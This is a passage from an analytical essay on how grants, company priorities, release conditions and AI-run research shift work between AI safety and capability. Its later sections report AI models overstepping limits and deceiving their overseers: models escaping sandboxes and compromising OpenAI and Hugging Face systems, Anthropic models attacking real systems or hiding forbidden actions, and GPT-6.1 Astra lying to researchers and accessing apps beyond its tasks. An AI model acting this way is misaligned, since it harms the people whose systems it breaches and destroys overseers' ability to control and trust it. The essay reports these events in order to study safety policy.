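The timing fits this explanation well. Safety's share of conference papers rose slowly until 2023, then almost tripled in 2024. Researchers submitted most of the 2024 papers between September 2023 and May 2024, late enough to have reacted to ChatGPT.

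It fits the recent grants much less well. Coefficient Giving's big increase in technical funding began in 2025, after most of the 2024 papers were out. The 2026 conferences in the table had deadlines in September 2025 and January 2026, so few projects from the new call could have contributed even to those, and the billion dollars of 2026 came later still.

Acknowledgements suggest that philanthropy has played a modest direct role too. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found Open Philanthropy credited in 120 safety papers, about 5 percent of those it could search. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals, was credited in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. Some of the credited researchers would have done the same work with other money.

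The older grants could have mattered less visibly, by helping specialists develop methods and problems that mainstream researchers could build on when they became interested. Without that work, already in place by 2022, the newcomers might have had less to start from. This would resemble Rockefeller's early support for molecular biology, which helped the field before it grew on other people's money. An evaluator could partly check this by counting how often the newcomers' papers cite early grant recipients. But many ideas also came from companies, and researchers cite the first paper on a topic whether or not somebody else would soon have written it.

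Better AI models also made safety research easier. A student with an ordinary computer and a small budget can now test a way of tricking a language model. In 2015 there was no such model to test, so much of the research on advanced AI had to be theoretical. Coefficient Giving cites this change as a reason for its 2025 expansion, so better models may have caused both the grants and some of the papers.

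A good estimate would compare the growth of safety research with that of other topics that became easier at the same time, such as language models. ETO reports that yearly research output on language models grew by 886 percent between 2019 and 2024. If the number of safety papers on language models grew only as fast as the number of other papers on them, safety research grew mainly because researchers moved to language models, not because they came to care more about safety. Nobody seems to have made this comparison with the conference data, although the classifications are public.

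Hiring by AI companies gave researchers another reason to switch to safety. A doctoral student who studies interpretability can hope for a job at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which pay far more than most non-profits. Coefficient Giving says some people it tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety at a large AI company. Geriatrics never had this advantage because it pays poorly.

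Public concern rose sharply in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. This was too late to affect any of the counts above. Its effect on later counts will be hard to measure, because the surge came within weeks of the largest grants in the field's history, and either could explain another jump in safety's share at the 2027 conferences.

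### Who decides what AI researchers study

Companies have more influence over AI research than they have over most academic fields. In *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson (2023) found that 38 percent of papers at leading AI conferences had at least one industry author by 2020, up from 22 percent in 2000. Companies produced nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index.

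Companies write a smaller part of the literature in safety research. Google DeepMind researchers contributed to 107 of the safety papers at the three conferences, OpenAI researchers to 74 and Anthropic researchers to 51, together about a tenth of the total at most. But company researchers can examine the strongest models' internal workings, change how they are trained and run experiments that no university could afford. Academics can usually study these models only by sending them text and reading the answers.

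Outside funders also spend far less than the companies. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend roughly $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly on data centres and their chips. The $1.8 billion that all safety funders together expected to give that year is about a quarter of 1 percent of that. Much of this equipment serves customers, so research spending is a fairer comparison. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025 alone, nearly four times the expected safety giving for 2026.

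Neither comparison includes the companies' own spending on safety, which they don't publish in any detail. Total safety spending is therefore larger than the grants alone. But philanthropists can't direct the companies' spending, and it can change whenever a company's needs change.

### A change of focus at Anthropic

Anthropic's interpretability team is a good example. It used to concentrate on fully explaining how neural networks work, by breaking a network into understandable parts and describing how the parts combined to produce its behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team had moved over the past year toward research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

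The researchers changed direction largely because of Anthropic's own models. Some had attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do, and the company needed people who could find out why. Its newest models had also become better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes monitoring their writing less useful. Lindsey's team therefore puts more effort into tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Fully explaining a model had also proved difficult, so some of the researchers might have changed direction anyway.

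This redirection was very easy for the researchers, who kept their employer, salaries, colleagues and computers, and could still use most of their skills. No panel had to judge whether they were qualified for the new work. NIH would have had to issue a call for proposals, hope that the right people applied, and review the proposals.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) describe a "strategic pivot" from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems directly relevant to making advanced AI go well. The two teams are among the most influential in the field, and other researchers may follow them because they want to collaborate with them, get hired or be cited. That could redirect a good part of interpretability research without any grants, though the evidence so far covers only the two teams.

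This change moves safety researchers from questions whose answers might be useful in ten years to questions their employer needs answered soon. It doesn't move anyone from capability research to safety research. It also wouldn't show up in a count of safety papers, because a paper that tries to explain a whole network and one that tests a monitoring tool both count as interpretability, and therefore as safety.

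A company can withdraw from safety research just as quickly. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 both leaders left, and OpenAI disbanded the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He joined Anthropic to continue the same kind of research.

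## Whether steering can raise AI safety work relative to capability work

People who want to steer AI toward safety may want more safety research, a higher ratio of safety to capability research, or slower capability research. A policy can achieve one of these aims without advancing another, or even while working against it. For example, a fellowship that brings a thousand newcomers into safety research doesn't slow capability research. When Jan Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, he changed where he did safety research, but the total amount stayed about the same.

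Trends in conference papers so far fit the first two aims but not the third. Safety's share of papers at the three leading AI conferences has grown, whatever the cause, but the number of other papers also rose, from 2,692 in 2019 to 11,505 in 2025.

### An example with 100 researchers

Suppose a field has 100 researchers, of whom 98 work on capability and 2 on safety. Suppose also that 30 percent of safety effort advances capability as well. This *spillover* counts toward both totals, so

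capability effort = capability researchers + 0.3 × safety researchers

In an example with invented numbers, a philanthropist pays for two more safety researchers. They could be converts from capability research or entrants from outside the field.

| | Safety researchers | Capability researchers | Capability effort | Ratio of safety to capability effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 2 | 98 | 98.6 | 2.0% |
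| Two converts | 4 | 96 | 97.2 | 4.1% |
| Two entrants | 4 | 98 | 99.2 | 4.0% |

The ratio of safety to capability work roughly doubles in both cases, but capability effort falls by 1.4 percent with converts and rises by 0.6 percent with entrants. These changes in capability effort are small because safety research is a small part of the field.

The ratio matters if AI becomes dangerous after a certain amount of capability work, however long that takes. Suppose the amount is 986 researcher-years. At the original pace, the field reaches it in ten years, by which time the two safety researchers have done 20 researcher-years of work. If two more safety researchers enter the field, it reaches that point about three weeks earlier but has done almost 40 researcher-years of safety work. If two capability researchers switch to safety instead, it gets there about seven weeks later than at the original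 pace, with slightly more than 40. If safety research is useful at all, doubling it is probably worth losing three weeks. Someone who thinks it is mostly useless would care only about when AI becomes dangerous.

Spillovers surely don't make ordinary safety research self-defeating, though people sometimes argue that they do. In this example, a new safety researcher lowers the ratio of safety to capability work only if their work advances capability as much as about 49 capability researchers do (98.6 ÷ 2). A few projects might come close to that, but ordinary safety research doesn't.

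### Training on human feedback

An average spillover of 30 percent could mean that every safety project helps capability 30 percent as much as an ordinary capability project does. It could also mean that 99 safety projects out of 100 don't help at all and one helps as much as 30 ordinary capability projects. An evaluator who examined ten of those hundred at random would miss that one nine times out of ten.

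The most disputed candidate is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and researchers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its predictions to train the first. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a step toward supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily judge. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT.

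Christiano defended RLHF research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have a basic solution working, and that companies would have adopted RLHF eventually. He guessed that his work at OpenAI made him one of the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, though not one of the top ten. He estimated that this work had brought powerful AI a few days closer.

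Oliver Habryka disagreed in the comments, arguing that RLHF explained most of ChatGPT's success, which he estimated had brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI. Christiano replied that ordinary training on good example conversations would have worked nearly as well. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because anyone could talk to it and few people had noticed how good language models had become.

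Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first seemed. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so his estimate of $10 billion in extra investment was an increase of 2 to 5 percent, which Christiano could accept. Christiano thought advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the extra money would go to unusually ambitious projects and start a race between Google and Microsoft.

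Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly in early 2023 that he called it commercially unviable. Microsoft may have trained it without RLHF, though this was an outsider's guess. If so, the chatbot's behavior would suggest that RLHF had no good substitute.

Christiano is probably right that somebody else would have developed RLHF. But if so, he also deserves less credit for its safety benefits, because those would have come later without him. He conceded that the more advanced methods he had hoped to build on RLHF needed models about 100 times larger than he had expected, so researchers could have waited and worked on something else. Both the harm and the benefit depend on how much sooner RLHF arrived because of his work, which nobody can observe.

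A funder can still use the RLHF case to choose topics. About a fifth of the safety papers at the three conferences were on training models toward desired behaviour, the area closest to RLHF. The next useful training method would presumably improve products too. Research on detecting whether a model is lying seems less likely to improve them, though Christiano's critics might have said the same about human feedback in 2017.

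### Safety tests that track capability

Spillover comes from real safety research. A separate problem arises when people relabel capability research as safety, which raises the apparent ratio of safety to capability work without changing the research itself. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how easily this could happen with the benchmarks safety researchers used at the time.

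The researchers first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 general tests, such as mathematics problems and medical exam questions. They put the test results on the same scale, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This score captured about 71 percent of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 percent means the order is the same, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to look less safe.

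| Benchmark | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −67% |
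| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the general capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA were in effect capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability.

Small choices in measurement could make a large difference. A *calibrated* model is right 70 percent of the time when it reports 70 percent confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5 percent correlation with the accuracy of chat models, because it also rewards accuracy. A measure of calibration error alone had a 20 percent correlation.

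A benchmark may be useful even if its scores correlate strongly with models' general capability. Truthfulness, for example, may really improve as models become more capable, in which case safety researchers should probably work on something else. A weak correlation doesn't show that a benchmark measures anything useful. Ren and colleagues also compared different models, so they did not show that any particular safety technique makes a model more capable.

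The study's models, such as Llama 3, are now far behind current ones, and correlations can change as models improve. Ren and colleagues thought that some robustness tests had once measured something distinct from capability but had since become ordinary capability tests. In 2025 Ren and others published MASK, a benchmark that tries to separate honesty from accuracy. It records a model's answer under neutral conditions, then checks whether the model contradicts that answer when given a reason to lie. On MASK, larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

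The old result still matters to anyone who wants to use benchmarks to steer research. If a funder rewards high scores on a test like TruthfulQA, the easiest way to score well is to train a bigger model. Ren and colleagues also blamed applicants who describe capability work as safety to please grant-makers, much as physicists did with their own funders. They recommended that anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, which takes very little work.

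### A small field beside a large industry

A small, young field should respond strongly to money. Only about 1,100 people work full-time on AI safety, so 110 new posts would enlarge the field by a tenth. Many AI researchers also seem sympathetic to safety work. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented at large AI conferences. Seventy-two percent thought the field should give safety research higher priority, but only about 4 percent of that year's papers at three such conferences were on safety.

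The gap suggests that a shortage of jobs or money holds some researchers back. But people can want a field to study a topic without wanting to study it themselves, and the survey didn't ask respondents to give up their current topic. The largest safety grants also came after much of the growth in papers, so it is plausible but not yet shown that researchers respond strongly to money.

The opposite view, that commercial money outweighs anything outsiders can offer, is more convincing for capability research. Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety because falling behind would hurt it too much. Companies can also replace the people they lose. If they hire outsiders to fill the posts of the two converts in the example, the philanthropist gets more safety research but no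 slowdown in capability research. Capability effort ends at 99.2, the same as if the philanthropist had recruited two entrants.

This is a strong objection to using grants to slow AI down, but a weak one to using them to increase safety research. A company's spending on data centres doesn't stop a university from hiring an interpretability researcher, though it may make that researcher more expensive.

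Companies also change direction for reasons other than money, sometimes in ways no outside funder could have paid for. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources toward safety after an unreleased model escaped its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain it.

### Bengio's call to leave

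Safety staff may also help capability research by making their employer look responsible to customers, regulators and job applicants. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an open letter in the newsletter Transformer asking researchers who prioritise safety to leave the leading AI companies. Bengio (2026) argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with shipping the next model. He admitted that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved.

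Bengio conceded that staff who stay have access to far more information and resources than outsiders. He was also recruiting for LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, and he wrote that it lacked time and people.

The people most likely to follow his advice already work on safety, so their leaving may do little to raise the ratio of safety to capability work. If both safety researchers in the example leave for a non-profit where their work has no spillover into capabilities, capability effort falls from 98.6 to 98 and the ratio stays at about 2.0 percent. If one capability researcher switches to safety instead, the ratio rises to 3.1 percent. These figures ignore any loss from giving up access to the strongest models.

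Bengio's case therefore depends mostly on how resignations affect public opinion and the companies' reputations, and it has some support. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, important staff who stayed publicly endorsed his view that AI companies may be racing toward catastrophe, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Two days later, Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies. Siddiqui linked this to the resignations and warnings, but also to disclosures that AI agents had broken out of their sandboxes. OpenAI had already paused training in August, before Coxon left, so resignations can't explain the first slowdown.

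Several people have since debated the wider question of whether safety-minded staff should quit. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, opposes "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He would prefer a global pause. If governments fail to agree on one, he wants the most safety-minded companies to be in the lead, so that they can stop together for as long as that lead lasts and spend the time on alignment research with very advanced AI. This backup plan needs good safety teams inside those companies, and Alexander thinks people who quit give it up for at most a tiny increase in the chance of a global pause.

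Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Alexander's plan is in practice the same as the openly nationalist one. In both cases, he says, people who consider themselves the good guys build dangerous AI as fast as they can to be first.

A safety researcher who stays at an AI company doesn't necessarily speed up the race, though Buterin has a point about racing. The effect of resigning depends a lot on who would fill the vacancy. If the company can easily hire an equally good replacement, resigning does little harm to safety and may win some public attention. Otherwise, the company may lose the person who would have found a serious fault in its next model. Some safety-minded people are also joining AI companies. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, described leaving a job at the field's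 main funder to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude.

### Making release depend on safety results

A company that can't sell a model until it passes a safety test loses money every week the model fails. That gives the company a commercial reason to put its best researchers and a lot of computing power on the problem, without persuasion or grants. A release condition like this could therefore be much stronger than the other ways to steer research. OpenAI tested the idea on itself in 2026.

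OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, the company must have safeguards even while developing it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

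OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, based its case for stronger safeguards on this incident and on early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI added safeguards and launched the model as GPT-6 Astra that same month, so the condition delayed the launch briefly at most.

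On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more persistent in completing tasks, but the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

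OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. That month, the company said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed the test is good evidence that a release condition can stop a release. OpenAI gave up a product it expected to be better than anything it was selling, which no philanthropist could have paid it to do. The failure also suggests that the test measured something other than capability, because a more capable model failed it. GPT-6.1 Astra would probably have easily passed a benchmark like TruthfulQA.

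The evidence that the condition redirected research is weaker. OpenAI has not published how many people or how much computing power it moved from capability work to safety work because of the failed tests, and some of its researchers may have spent the delay making the next model more capable. The shelved model may also have been a bad product. Customers don't want an agent that lies to them and opens their accounts without permission, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back anyway. A harder test of the condition would be a model that is pleasant to use but dangerous in ways customers never notice.

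OpenAI also enforces the condition itself. A group of its leaders recommends safeguards and top management can reject the recommendation, although a board committee oversees these decisions. NIH was in a similar position when it both funded pathogen research and decided which projects needed outside review. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company's practices fit the law in California and the EU. Some of its internal practices go further than the law requires, according to the framework, and OpenAI can weaken those if they become too expensive.

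A company that holds back alone may lose customers to a less careful rival, and the work then continues elsewhere, as it did after some funding bans. OpenAI has acknowledged this problem and proposed that all leading developers show adequate safeguards before exceeding agreed levels of capability. The proposal leaves open both the exact threshold and how a developer would pass the safety check, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. Whether such a rule changes what anyone works on depends on those details.

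A rule about release also doesn't cover what a company does with a model internally. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. The paper treats full "safety cases", like those in aviation or nuclear power, as a goal. If companies followed such a rule strictly, capability researchers could not continue a training run until someone had done the safety work.

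Release conditions are the strongest candidate for what shifts company effort most. But the evidence comes mainly from one company's behaviour over about four months, after an embarrassing accident and under heavy public pressure.

### When AI systems do the research

Most methods of steering a research field change what people want to study, so they matter less as AI systems do more of the research. An AI system has no reputation to lose and no laboratory to refit, so a company can move thousands of copies from one topic to another in an afternoon. The direction of research then depends more on whoever decides how to use the computers.

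Suppose the 100 researchers in the earlier example now have AI systems that do as much work as 900 more people, and the company assigns 2 percent of this work to safety. Suppose also that the systems are half as productive at safety research as at capability research, because capability research more often has a clear score to improve. The spillover is still 30 percent.

| | Safety effort | Capability effort | Ratio |
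| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% of AI work on safety | 11 | 983.3 | 1.1% |
| The same, plus two human converts | 13 | 981.9 | 1.3% |
| 8% of AI work on safety | 38 | 937.4 | 4.1% |

Two human researchers switching to safety doubled the ratio of safety to capability work before, but now they raise it only from 1.1 to 1.3 percent. An executive can have a much larger effect, without recruiting anybody, by assigning another 6 percent of the computing power to safety.

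Such a decision is also easy to reverse, and Leike's team at OpenAI found that being promised computing power doesn't guarantee receiving it. Safety research competes for that power with paying customers as well as capability research. Siddiqui reported that in September 2026, demand for Astra was so high that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan.

Philanthropists can buy computing power for independent researchers, though those researchers will rarely have the strongest unreleased models to run on it. Governments could require companies to spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety. But inspectors would probably find it easier to check how many chips a job used than to judge its purpose, and a company might count the training that makes its chatbot more pleasant as safety work. Ren and colleagues found the same problem with benchmarks.

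Alexander's backup plan depends on AI doing a lot of safety research quickly. If the leading company in the example put all its AI systems on safety for six months, those systems would do 225 researcher-years of work, more than the two human safety researchers could do in a century. But the company would have to stop capability research just when it was most valuable, and Buterin doubts it would be willing to.

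The company would also have to trust the results. GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly tried to deceive the people testing it. A system like that could still be useful for capability research, because the company can see whether the new model scores higher. A false result about safety might go unnoticed for much longer. If a person needs two weeks to check each researcher-year of AI safety work, checking all 225 would take one person almost nine years. The two human safety researchers can do only one year of work between them in those six months, so the company would need many more people who understand safety research, and would have to train them before the six months began.
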